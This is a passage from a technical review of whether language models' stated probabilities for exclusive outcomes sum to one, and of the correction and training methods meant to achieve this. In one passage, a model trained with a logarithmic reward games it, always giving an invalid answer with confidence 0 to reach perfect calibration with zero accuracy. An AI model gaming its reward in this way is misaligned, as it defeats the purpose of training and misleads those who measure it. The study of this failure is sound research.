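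The models nearly always passed the sum test, even though they could not see their other answers. A median can hide a minority of bad totals, and most of the sets contained only two outcomes. Still, the models did far better than those Freedman and Toni tested, and the results show that current models can give probabilities that sum to one without copying from an earlier reply. The models differed on the harder test, where Gemini and Haiku had average gaps of 0.64 and 0.80 on items that described the sources' reliability in words and involved a chain of linked claims.

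Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model. In the five models with more than a few large gaps, the direct answers were on average about two to five times as far from the truth when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. Part of this is unavoidable, since two numbers that should be equal can't both be right if they differ. A gap is therefore a useful warning when nobody knows the correct answer, but it doesn't show which number is wrong. When the gap was large, the value implied by the model's other answers was closer to the truth than the direct answer in 64% of cases for Gemini, but in only 28% for Haiku.

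Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over wordings would remove much of the error. Gemini's gaps tended to persist on the same items. Longer reasoning did not reduce the gap. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and had the smallest gap, while Gemini used about 4,400. A model's gap was also no smaller on the wordings of a question that it reasoned about for longer.

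### Conditions that bring totals close to one

The table brings together the results for exhaustive sets. "Separate" means that the model could not see its other answers.

| Model | Outcomes | How researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, stated | 2 | Separate | Missed by more than 0.1 in 59% of pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token | 2 and 3 | Separate | Averages of 0.74 and 0.71 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 2 and 3 | Separate | Averages of 1.05 and 1.03 |
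| Jev | 2 and 3 | Separate | Averages of 1.05 and 1.14 |
| GPT-5, stated | 2 and 4 | Recent answers visible | Average errors of 0.00004 and 0.001 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, stated | 4 | Separate | Average error of at most 0.008 |
| Seven models from Potash's test, stated | Mostly 2 | Separate | Median errors of 0 to 0.02 |

Jev did clearly better with only two outcomes, but Qwen's average totals were about as far from one with two outcomes as with three. GPT-OSS-120B's totals came very close to one with four. The number of outcomes therefore affects models less consistently than people. Joint questions helped GPT-OSS-120B, but it had little error left to remove on the basic set. Models can produce a good total without seeing the other answers, and Jev failed to produce one even when it saw them.

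Newer models generally do better, but the main reason may be reasoning rather than age. Qwen3.8-27B came out a year after GPT-OSS-120B and had much worse totals. All the models with totals very close to one could reason before answering, whereas Li and colleagues had switched off Qwen's reasoning and GPT-4o had to reply with a score alone. A model that reasons can identify a question as part of an exhaustive set and calculate the other probabilities before it replies. Potash's finding about longer reasoning does not contradict this, because all seven of his models did some reasoning. To separate the effects of age and reasoning, researchers would need to run the same model on the same lists with its reasoning on and off.

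The type of question also differed. Potash's prompts and those about stock returns contained records from which a model could calculate an answer, while Qwen and Jev had to judge what a text meant. Good totals for events also don't guarantee that a model interprets probability words coherently. Petridis and colleagues found that the numbers models assign to "likely" and "unlikely" total less than 100 on average.

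Potash's items about a pump with exactly one of three faults are the closest test to the boiler example. Some of these gave the frequency of symptoms in words such as "usually", so the models had to supply their own numbers. Six of the seven models still had average gaps of only 0.04 to 0.11 between their direct forecast of a breakdown and the one implied by their probabilities for the three faults. But the prompt included an inspection log and described how often each fault produced each symptom, which is much more information than a homeowner gives by reporting only that the boiler keeps shutting down.

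## Corrections made when the model answers

Software can correct a model's incoherent probabilities before a user sees them, without changing the model. Each method depends on an assumption about what went wrong, and if that assumption is false, the correction can make the numbers worse. Most methods work only on numbers, so another step has to turn the results into hedging words.

### Dividing by the total

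Normalization takes the probabilities q_1 to q_n that a model gave to n outcomes, adds them up to get S, and divides each one by S:

p_i = q_i / S.

The probabilities in the boiler answer, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, add up to 1.7, so normalizing them gives 0.41, 0.29 and 0.29. Their ratios stay the same, so the result is right if the model inflated every probability by the same factor.

Dividing by the total does not remove other kinds of error. In the noise model of Costello and Watts, true probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 became average estimates of 0.58, 0.26 and 0.26. Dividing these by their total of 1.1 gives 0.53, 0.24 and 0.24, which moves the sensor's estimate further from its true value of 0.6. If we knew that noise was the cause, we could recover the true probabilities exactly. The total for three outcomes is 1 + d, so d is 0.1, and applying (q − d)/(1 − 2d) to each average estimate q gives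 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

Normalization also hides an omitted outcome. Suppose the control board could be at fault too, but nobody listed it. A model gives the sensor 0.4, the pipe 0.1 and the fan 0.1, which is a good forecast if the board has the remaining 0.4. Normalization raises the three to 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. The owner now sees a two-thirds chance that the sensor is broken. She no longer sees the original total of 0.6, from which she could have noticed that something was missing.

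### Rival answers from the model

Many questions come without a list of possible answers, so *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) has the model write one. They think that models tend to accept a claim they have little information about just because it appears in the prompt. A model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume that this effect inflates confidence in related claims by about the same factor, which is the case where normalization works.

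The model first answers the question, then writes several rival answers and rates each answer in a separate prompt. If f is the model's confidence, a its original answer and r a rival, the corrected confidence is

f(a)/β, where β = max(1, f(a) + Σ_r f(r) × u(r) × k(r)).

The weights u and k correct for overlap between answers. A small language model estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another. The weight u(r) is one divided by the number of rivals that imply r, counting r itself, so two wordings of the same rival each count as half. The weight k(r) is the estimated probability that r and the original answer contradict each other.

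One trivia question asked what a character in the film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case. Qwen3-8B answered "a gun", and when asked if this was correct, it gave "yes" a token probability of 1.00. It also gave 1.00 to a bomb and to a stash of drugs, and 0.92 to a set of keys. "A jar of pickles" and "a jar of pickled gherkins" each counted about half. "A secret weapon" counted for almost nothing, because a gun can be a secret weapon. With β at 5.91, confidence in "a gun" fell to 0.17. The reference answer was "a machine gun", so the correction sharply lowered the model's confidence in an answer that was nearly right.

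The floor of one applies when the answer and its rivals total less than one. The confidence then stays unchanged, because the model may have failed to list a rival that it would rate as plausible. This avoids the mistake in the control-board example, but the method therefore never raises a probability that is too low.

The full method, DINCo, averages this corrected confidence with the share of sampled answers that match the original. The table shows the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten bands by confidence. TriviaQA and SimpleQA are sets of short factual questions.

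| Model and questions | Type of confidence | Uncorrected | Divided by β | DINCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | Token | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | Stated | 0.310 | 0.232 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | Token | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.177 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Token | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | Token | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.088 |

Dividing by β reduced the error in every row, though averaging in the sampled answers then increased Qwen3-1.7B's error. The overlap weights were essential, because without them dividing by β raised Qwen3-8B's token-based error to 0.358, worse than with no correction.

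A low corrected confidence does not show which answer is right. When GPT-4.1 was asked how many years a mufti of Tunisia had served, it stated 100% confidence in "two" and at least 80% in each of nine other numbers. The weighted total was 9.56, so its confidence in "two" fell to 10%. The correct answer, three, was one of the other numbers that had received 100%.

DINCo has done less well on a newer model. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) tested how well it separates GPT-5's right answers from its wrong ones in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*. They measured the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. DINCo scored 0.71, 0.56 and 0.52 on three sets of questions, while asking GPT-5 for its confidence scored 0.86, 0.76 and 0.78. This comparison did not measure calibration, so DINCo's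 confidence levels might still have been closer to GPT-5's actual accuracy.

### A whole distribution in one reply

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, ask the model to adjust its own confidences. For open-ended questions, their prompt tells the model to reason step by step, propose fewer than five possible answers, always include "None of the above", and state confidences that sum to 1. The answer with the highest confidence becomes the model's reply. "None of the above" covers every answer the model has not listed, so the confidences for the listed answers can sum to less than 1.

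GPT-4.1's calibration error on open-ended questions was 0.277 when it stated a single confidence, 0.186 when it gave two guesses with a probability for each, and 0.100 when it stated a distribution. The much smaller Qwen3-4B's error fell from 0.630 to 0.331, but the model remained badly overconfident. Accuracy barely changed for either model.

An example with nine answer options shows how a model reaches a total of one. When asked for a single confidence, the model gave 0.98. When asked for two guesses, it gave them 0.95 and 0.35, a total of 1.30. When asked for a distribution, it first gave no probability to the five least likely options, then gave them 0.05 each on the grounds that every option needed a probability. The total was then 1.15, which the model identified as too high in its reasoning. It cut the five options to 0.02 each and left its top option at 0.60. Normalizing instead would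 have lowered the top option to 0.52.

Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered. These are the results on open-ended questions, with discrimination measured as in the GPT-5 test:

| Version | GPT-4.1, calibration error | GPT-4.1, discrimination | Qwen3-4B, calibration error | Qwen3-4B, discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.100 | 0.718 | 0.331 | 0.681 |
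| No "None of the above" | 0.126 | 0.688 | 0.501 | 0.597 |
| No instruction to sum to 1 | 0.175 | 0.733 | 0.435 | 0.693 |
| No instruction, then normalization | 0.125 | 0.674 | 0.302 | 0.636 |

Normalizing afterwards helped calibration. Calibration was better than with the full prompt for Qwen3-4B, and for both models on multiple-choice questions. But average discrimination was worse than with the full prompt for both models and both types of question, so normalizing afterwards was not an adequate substitute for asking for a distribution.

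The calibration gains came from the hardest questions, where models gave similar confidences to many answers. Dividing each confidence by their large total lowered it towards the models' low accuracy. On a difficult medical exam, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.115 with normalization and 0.290 with the full prompt. Normalization did worse on a broader set of exam questions that GPT-4.1 mostly got right, with an error of 0.129 compared with 0.045 for the full prompt.

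Normalization can affect discrimination because it divides by a different total on each question. Suppose a model gives its top answer 0.9 on one question and 0.6 on another, and the other answers total 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second. Normalization changes the top answers to 0.50 and 0.67, which reverses their order. This helps if a large total is a sign that the top answer is likely to be wrong. It may do harm on open-ended questions, where the total also depends on how many alternatives the model listed. For GPT-4.1, normalizing the unconstrained answers raised discrimination from 0.680 to 0.750 on multiple-choice questions but lowered it from 0.733 to 0.674 on open-ended ones.

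Asking for a distribution works badly in mathematics. On olympiad problems, Qwen3-4B was less accurate when it stated a distribution than when it stated a single confidence (0.670 versus 0.734), and its calibration error was higher (0.305 versus 0.239). Wang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step calculation leads to one result and leaves few plausible alternatives to list.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin object more broadly that a model can make a list total one by simple arithmetic. The total is then weak evidence that its judgments agree, and Jev's answers about single labels did conflict with its choice among all three. They also cite Nafar and colleagues, who found that separate questions followed by normalization gave better estimates than a joint question when models supplied the probabilities for a network of linked events. A joint question may therefore not always be better.

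### The nearest coherent set

Another correction replaces the model's numbers with the closest coherent set. Hess and Levine prove that each of their distance measures gives exactly one closest set, provided that some coherent set is a finite distance away. Minimizing squared distance shifts every probability by the same amount, as described earlier, while minimizing logarithmic distance shifts every outcome's log-odds by the same amount. Hess and Levine also consider a version of the logarithmic distance that swaps the given and corrected probabilities in the formula.

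| Method | Sensor | Pipe | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Normalization | 0.412 | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| Squared distance | 0.467 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| Logarithmic distance | 0.462 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Reversed logarithmic distance | 0.436 | 0.282 | 0.282 |

If each number were a frequency that a separate observer had counted over the same number of trials, the reversed version would give the coherent probabilities that best explain the counts. A model's answers are not counts of this kind, so this is a weak reason to prefer the reversed version here.

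Moving to the nearest coherent set guarantees a better score whichever outcome occurs, but normalization may not improve the score. In the earlier example of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05, if the first outcome happens, the squared-error penalty is 0.0525 for the original numbers, 0.0450 for the nearest coherent set and 0.0794 after normalization, which lowers the favourite's probability too much.

Unlike normalization, this method can also use answers about overlapping events. Suppose a model gives the sensor a probability of 0.6 and the other two causes 0.3 each. The nearest set that sums to 1, by squared distance, is 0.53, 0.23 and 0.23. If the model also gives "not the sensor" a probability of 0.4, which supports the original 0.6, the nearest set becomes 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22.

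However, the guarantee holds only if the list is complete. In the control-board example, the squared-distance correction would raise 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.53, 0.23 and 0.23. If the unlisted board turned out to be the cause, the correction would increase the penalty on the three listed causes from 0.18 to 0.39.

### Lower and upper probabilities

Yang and colleagues have the model give a range for each answer instead of a single number, from the lowest plausible probability to the highest defensible one. A range can distinguish a fair three-way draw, where each outcome has a probability of exactly one third, from complete ignorance, where each could have any probability from 0 to 1.

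The ranges should pass the same range test as words. The prompt states that the lower bounds must total at most one, and a program repeats the request until they do. The program then computes an uncertainty score,

1 − Σ l_i,

where l_i is the lower bound for answer i. Lower bounds of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 0.2, the share of probability that the model has not committed to any answer. The score ignores the upper bounds, so the program does not check them, and a reply could get through with upper bounds that total less than one.

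To test the score, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini examples of a hidden rule for changing the letters of a word. With more examples, the model made fewer mistakes and the score fell, but the uncertainty implied by a single stated confidence stayed high. On factual and exam questions, the ranges separated Gemini 2.5 Pro's right and wrong answers better than a single confidence did, with separation scores of 0.79, 0.73 and 0.71 against 0.73, 0.69 and 0.67, but there was little difference for GPT-5.

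The same researchers also tried single probabilities, expressed as betting prices. The model states how much it would pay for a ticket on each answer, and the program repeats the request until the prices total exactly $1. Repeating the request guarantees that the final numbers pass the test, but it can discard replies that would have shown the model's judgments to be incoherent.

In a third variant, the model rates how possible each answer is. The only requirement is that at least one answer is fully possible, so the ratings need not total one. This is close to reading "possible" as "not ruled out", which also gives a speaker no amounts to add up.

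Ranges are harder to check against the facts than single probabilities. Some scoring rules reward a forecaster for stating her true probability. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) note in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that earlier work proved no deterministic scoring rule can do this for forecasts that consist of a set of beliefs.

### From corrected numbers to hedging words

All of these methods produce numbers, so a model that answers in words needs another step. The obvious procedure is to ask the model for a probability for each outcome, correct the set, and then choose a hedging word for each corrected number. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for choosing the words, although they designed it for single answers.

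Their method starts with an estimate of how confident the model is in an answer. The most useful estimate came from sampling 20 answers and counting how many had the same meaning. The estimate takes the form of a distribution with a mean μ, and the program corrects the mean with

μ′ = σ(w × ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + b),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability. The program learns w and b from questions with known answers.

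The researchers built a table of hedging phrases to put the corrected estimate into words. A model put each phrase into sentences that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home". Three small models then rated how confident each sentence sounded, which gave each phrase a distribution of ratings. The program finds the five phrases whose distributions are closest to the corrected estimate, and another model uses them to rewrite the answer.

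The rewritten answers conveyed the intended confidence well. The confidence that the three models read in them had a correlation above 0.9 with the target. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rewriting lowered the calibration error of GPT-OSS-20B's wording from 0.392 to 0.179, while telling the model to hedge when unsure lowered it only to 0.375.

The three models that rated the phrases also judged the rewritten answers. Their instructions included human ratings as a guide, and their ratings correlated at about 0.85 with people's on a separate benchmark. Still, Petridis and colleagues found that models rate both positive and negative hedging words higher than people do, so wording that suits models may sound less confident to people.

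The method also corrects one claim at a time, so probabilities that sum to 1 can stop doing so even before any words are chosen. Suppose three causes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the program has fitted w = 0.5 and b = 0 to a model that is usually overconfident. The formula turns them into 0.55, 0.33 and 0.33, a total of 1.22. It would be better to calibrate each probability, then restore the sum to 1, then choose the words. Even then, the rewriting model receives only one answer and its suggested phrases, so it cannot compare its wording with that used for the other causes.

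### Rounding that undoes the correction

Choosing the nearest word for each outcome can undo a correction. Suppose a model gives the three causes probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.34, which total 1.18. The nearest coherent set by squared distance is 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28. In the earlier five-word vocabulary, where the words stand for 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, both sets become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, so the correction changes none of the words and they still total 1.2.

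A larger correction can change the words, but different methods may produce the same words. The table of corrections for 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 contains four different coherent sets, and all four round to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. The values of those words total 0.9, much closer to one than the original 1.7.

A program could instead choose all the words together and accept only combinations whose values total between 0.9 and 1.1. For probabilities of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28, the closest such combination is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. But this gives the sensor and the pipe different words even though they are equally likely. With so few words to choose from, it is clearer to say that the sensor and the pipe are equally likely and the fan slightly less likely, or to give the numbers.

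More hedging phrases would reduce the rounding error, but only if readers can tell them apart. Duan and colleagues describe hedging words as a coarse signal and say people interpret them differently across subjects and cultures, which limits the use of any single table.

Ranges are easier to translate into words. Suppose a model gives the sensor a range of 0.7 to 0.9, the pipe 0.05 to 0.3 and the fan 0 to 0.2. On the current IPCC scale, "likely" covers the first range and "unlikely" covers each of the others. A word that covers a range has a lower bound at least as low and an upper bound at least as high, so if the model's ranges pass the range test, the words pass too. But it can be hard to find a word that covers each range. A range of 0.25 to 0.4, for example, crosses the boundary between "unlikely" and "about as likely as not", so neither term covers it. A vaguer word such as "possible"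 might, but passing the test means less when the words are vaguer.

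## Training methods that make outcomes add up

The corrections in the previous section leave the model unchanged, so software has to repeat them for every answer. Training could instead produce a model whose stated probabilities add up without correction. Researchers have rewarded models for accurate confidence, penalized them for incoherent probabilities, and taught them to hedge each answer with words that match how often they give it. Most of this work deals with numerical probabilities rather than hedging words.

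### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reasoning models usually learn by trial and error. The model attempts a question many times, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the model has nothing to lose by sounding certain about a guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model writes a stated probability q next to its answer and receives

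c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With q at 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out at

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. That leaves p², which is largest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right.

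Only some of the other scores that reward honest probabilities can replace the squared error. With a logarithmic score, an answer with an even chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer given with confidence 0 earns 0. An honest attempt earns more than that only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing task with five options, where the model could also give an invalid answer. After training with the logarithmic score, the model gave the invalid answer with confidence 0 almost every time, which resulted in perfect calibration but zero accuracy. The model trained with the squared error chose the right option 34% of the time and was still well calibrated.

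The reward scores each answer's confidence separately, so it can make the confidences add up only by making each one accurate. If the probabilities of three possible causes are 0.6 for the sensor, 0.2 for the pipe and 0.2 for the fan, a model that states the true probability of each cause it names will give numbers that total one. But a fully trained model would always name the sensor, because the average reward for that answer is 0.36, compared with 0.04 for the pipe. The reward would then no longer keep its confidence in the pipe accurate. This matters less during training, because the model makes 32 attempts at each question and some of them end in less likely answers.

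Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions about short passages, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them. Ordinary training for right answers gave a calibration error of 0.37, and the new reward gave 0.03 with almost the same accuracy. On six unfamiliar datasets, the error was 0.46 with ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward. The new reward helped the newer Qwen3-8B less, lowering its HotpotQA error from 0.36 to 0.23.

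To check the totals, the researchers sampled several replies to each question, averaged the stated probabilities of replies that gave the same answer, and added up the averages. The total should not exceed one, but it can be lower because the samples may miss some possible answers. On HotpotQA, the totals clustered tightly around one. On unfamiliar datasets, they were above one, though closer to it than after ordinary training. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that their model may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

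Even a perfectly calibrated model can state confidences that total more than 1. Suppose every question has two plausible answers, and each attempt reaches the right one 70% of the time. A model that always states 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but when two attempts disagree, their confidences total 1.4. The calibration score does not reveal the problem because the wrong answer, which gets far too much confidence, appears in only 30% of replies. For better totals, the confidence stated in one attempt would have to reflect the chance that another would end differently. Training on similar questions may teach the model to do this, which would fit the better totals on HotpotQA.

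### Several answers in one reply

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the reward to replies that list several answers, each with a stated probability. The reward is the number of right answers listed minus the average squared error of the stated probabilities. For questions with only one right answer, an extra reward for correct formatting keeps the sum of the probabilities at or below one. If the sum is below one, the remainder is the probability that the right answer is missing from the list, which the control-board example in the previous section needed.

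In one reply about a patient, the model gave tuberculosis a probability of 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30. When Qwen3-8B was trained this way and asked for three answers to each modified HotpotQA question, it included the right one about 27% of the time. Three separate replies from a model trained to give single answers included it about 22% of the time and used almost three times as many tokens. On a set of medical diagnoses, however, the three-answer model's first answer was right in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

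The limit on the total applies to answers elicited jointly, in the same reply. A model could satisfy it and still give incoherent probabilities when asked about each diagnosis separately. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that this kind of training might carry over to separate questions because it encourages a model to reason about related events, but they did not test this.

### Does better calibration improve the totals?

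Matta and colleagues sampled 16 replies to each of 1,500 short factual questions from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. After each reply, they asked the model how likely its answer was to be right, and they then added up the stated probabilities of the different answers to each question. These totals differed from one by 5.1 on average, which implies typical totals of around six. Totals of token probabilities differed from one by 4.1 on average. Stated and token probabilities were both close to one for most answers, so each new answer added almost one to the total.

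They conclude that calibration has little to do with whether confidence obeys the rules of probability. Part of their evidence comes from two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Confidence in the final answer should equal confidence in the first step multiplied by confidence in the second step given the first. The table shows how this measure and one other changed when an intervention lowered the calibration error.

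| Change | Calibration error | Other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step | 0.271 to 0.212 | Mismatch on two-step questions fell from 0.244 to 0.144 |
| Training Llama 3.1 70B further on human preferences | 0.365 to 0.325 | Mismatch on two-step questions grew by 15% |
| Sampling 16 replies instead of 4, in six models | 0.436 to 0.339 | Differences between rewordings grew from 0.438 to 0.508 |

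These results are more mixed than the conclusion suggests, since thinking step by step improved both measures. They also cannot answer the question for the sum test, because "confidence" in all three comparisons meant the share of sampled replies that agreed with an answer, and those shares always add up to one. None of the changes trained a model to be accurate about its confidence, either.

Stated probabilities from the other models that Matta and colleagues tested suggest that better-calibrated models roughly tend to have totals closer to one. The four models with calibration errors above 0.8 had totals that differed from one by 5.0 to 7.5 on average. Llama 3 8B had a calibration error of 0.64 and a difference of 3.6, while Llama 3.3 70B had an error of 0.43 and a difference of 0.9. Overconfidence probably explains both problems, because a model that assigns high probabilities to every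 wrong answer is badly calibrated and has a high total.

Llama 3.2 3B seems to be an exception, with a calibration error of 0 and totals that differed from 1 by exactly 1. These figures would result if the model gave every answer a probability of 0 and got every question wrong. Its totals of 0 would then be correct, because the right answer was never on the list. Distance from 1 is therefore a poor measure when the list contains only the answers a model gave. The total for such a list may correctly be below 1, although a total of 6 for mutually exclusive answers is always wrong.

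Damani and colleagues tested this more directly by training the confidence itself. Calibration improved and the totals across outcomes moved toward one, but they came close to it only on the kind of question used in training.

### Penalizing incoherence

Another approach is to measure the incoherence of a model's answers and train against it. Burns and colleagues (2022) did this for a probe in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, in this case to produce a probability that a statement is true. For a statement x+ and its negation x−, the loss was

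[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities total one. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term adds a penalty, which is 0.25 in that case. The loss reaches zero only if one statement gets 1 and the other 0. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.09 even when they are well founded, so training pushes the probe's outputs toward 0 and 1. Training the probe does not change the language model or the words and numbers it gives to users.

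Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) trained the language model itself in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, with a loss tied to a fixed set of facts and rules. A common loss for such rules, called semantic loss, treats a model's answers as independent yes-or-no draws and takes

−ln(probability that the draws obey the rule).

A loss of this kind favours certainty, so it would penalise probabilities that reflect real uncertainty among three causes, even if they total 1. Under the rule that exactly one of three causes is behind a boiler fault, probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 give a loss of 0. Probabilities of 1/3 each give a loss of 0.81, because three independent draws with those chances obey the rule only 44% of the time. Three probabilities of 0.5, which total 1.5, give a loss only slightly worse, at 0.98.

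The guaranteed betting loss does not have this fault, because it is zero for every coherent set. Andrews and Sarkar propose using it as a training reward for whole groups of answers, but they have not trained a model this way. Dragonevskiy (2026) did so in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* for pairs of answers, using token probabilities.

### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy first explains why ordinary training may leave answers incoherent. Suppose half the authors in a training text blame the sensor and half deny that it is at fault. Seventy percent of those who blame it write formally, and 70% of the others write casually. A model that predicts this text perfectly will assign a probability of 0.7 to the sensor being at fault when the question is formal and 0.3 when it is casual.

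Within each style, the model's probabilities for the sensor and "not the sensor" add up to 1. But if a user asks about the sensor formally and about "not the sensor" casually, the model gives 0.7 both times, which adds up to 1.4. Training on more text from the same authors would not help, because predicting that text well requires the model to answer this way. Training has to compare answers to different questions to remove the conflict.

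The comparison takes the form of a bettor who profits from inconsistent prices. The penalties are the largest profits the bettor could guarantee per unit staked:

|P(A) + P(not A) − 1| / 2 and |P₁(A) − P₂(A)| / 2,

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the model gives the same statement in two question formats. One format was a yes-or-no question in Russian and the other a true-or-false question in English.

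In the main experiments, Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on statements whose truth was known, with and without the penalties. Some runs also included a squared-error term that rewards accurate probabilities, much like the one Damani and colleagues use. The table converts the bettor's profits into distances between probabilities.

| Training | Distance of P(A) + P(not A) from one, median | Difference between formats, mean |
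|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Right answers only | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Right answers and squared error | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Right answers and penalties | 0.006 | 0.09 |
| All three | 0.003 | 0.08 |

The row without the squared error comes from an earlier experiment with heavier penalties. In two of its four runs, the model became coherent but lost accuracy. Models that failed this way either gave 0.5 to everything or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. With all three terms, eight of ten runs avoided these failures, and average accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% after training on right answers alone.

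The squared-error term alone halved the distance for a statement and its negation but did not reduce the difference between formats. This is further evidence that accurate confidence produces only part of the coherence. The penalties produced most of the rest, at least for the kinds of question used in training.

Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, improved less on average. Its mean distance from one fell from 0.44 to 0.15, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 82%. The effect mostly held when Dragonevskiy replaced the Russian phrase for "it is not the case that" with one that had not appeared in training. The median distance was then 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the model without the penalties.

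The method was less stable at 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs fell to 51% accuracy on facts. Four further runs with a lighter penalty or a stronger squared-error term avoided this drop. The untrained 7B model was also close to certain on most questions, which makes coherence easy to achieve, because a model that gives 1 to a statement and 0 to its negation passes the test whether or not its answers are correct.

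These experiments do not show that probabilities would add up across longer lists. A model could give each of the three boiler causes 0.4 and each negation 0.6. Each pair would total one, so the penalty for negations would be zero, but the causes would total 1.2. The corresponding penalty for a list of three is |S − 1|/3, where S is the sum of the three probabilities. This penalty would be simple to add, but the squared-error term would still be necessary because a model could avoid the new penalty by giving every cause 1/3.

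Training a model to predict its own behaviour could also make its stated probabilities coherent. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) taught a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with a different chance of heads. For half the coins, the model saw only flips, not the probability. It learned to produce heads about as often as it should, but it could not state the chance correctly. The researchers then rewarded stated probabilities that predicted the model's own flips well. For ten coins held out of this training, agreement between the stated chance and the model's frequency of heads rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

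The frequencies of heads and tails always total one, so stated probabilities that matched them exactly would pass the sum test. Pres and colleagues scored only the chance of heads, though, and an R² of 0.64 allows sizeable errors. Matching what a model expresses to how often it gives an answer also works for hedging words.

### Training the words

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trains models to hedge their answers in words. The researchers sampled ten answers from a model for each of 5,654 factual questions. They compared each answer with the other nine and used the share that did not contradict it as the model's confidence. For short answers, this is nearly the same as grouping them by meaning and measuring the size of each group. A table based on the averages of Vogel and colleagues then supplied a phrase:

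| Confidence | Phrase |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | Impossible |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Almost impossible |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | Unlikely |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | Somewhat doubtful |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | Possible |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | Likely |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | Quite likely |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | Very likely |
| 0.90 to 1 | Certain |

In one version of the method, another model worked the hedging phrase into the answer, and in the other, a template added a sentence such as "It is likely" at the end. The researchers then trained the original model on its own hedged answers. They didn't include information about which answers were right, because they wanted the model's words to reflect its existing uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty was justified.

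If ten answers to the boiler question name the sensor six times, the pipe three times and the fan once, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The matching phrases are "likely", "unlikely" and "impossible". Their lower bounds total 0.75 and their upper bounds total 1.1, so they pass the range test. Phrases chosen this way will always pass, because the shares total one and each lies within its phrase's range.

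The method's actual shares differ slightly because it compares each answer only with the other nine. An answer that appears k times out of ten gets a confidence of (k − 1)/9, so the three causes get 0.56, 0.22 and 0, a total of 0.78. The phrases still pass because (k − 1)/9 and k/10 fall in the same row of the table for every k from 1 to 10, so the phrases are the same as with the full shares.

This assumes that different answers contradict each other. "A sensor" and "a pressure sensor" can both be right, so both can get high confidence and the shares can total more than one. This total doesn't show a fault in the hedging words, because the sum test applies only to answers that exclude each other.

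Shares that total one within a question can still conflict with shares for related questions. Matta and colleagues measured a model's confidence in its answers to two-step questions, both with and without the answer to the first step supplied. Supplying that answer makes the question easier, so confidence should not fall, but it fell on 31% of questions. If hedging words follow such shares closely, they will conflict in the same way.

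### How faithful the trained words are

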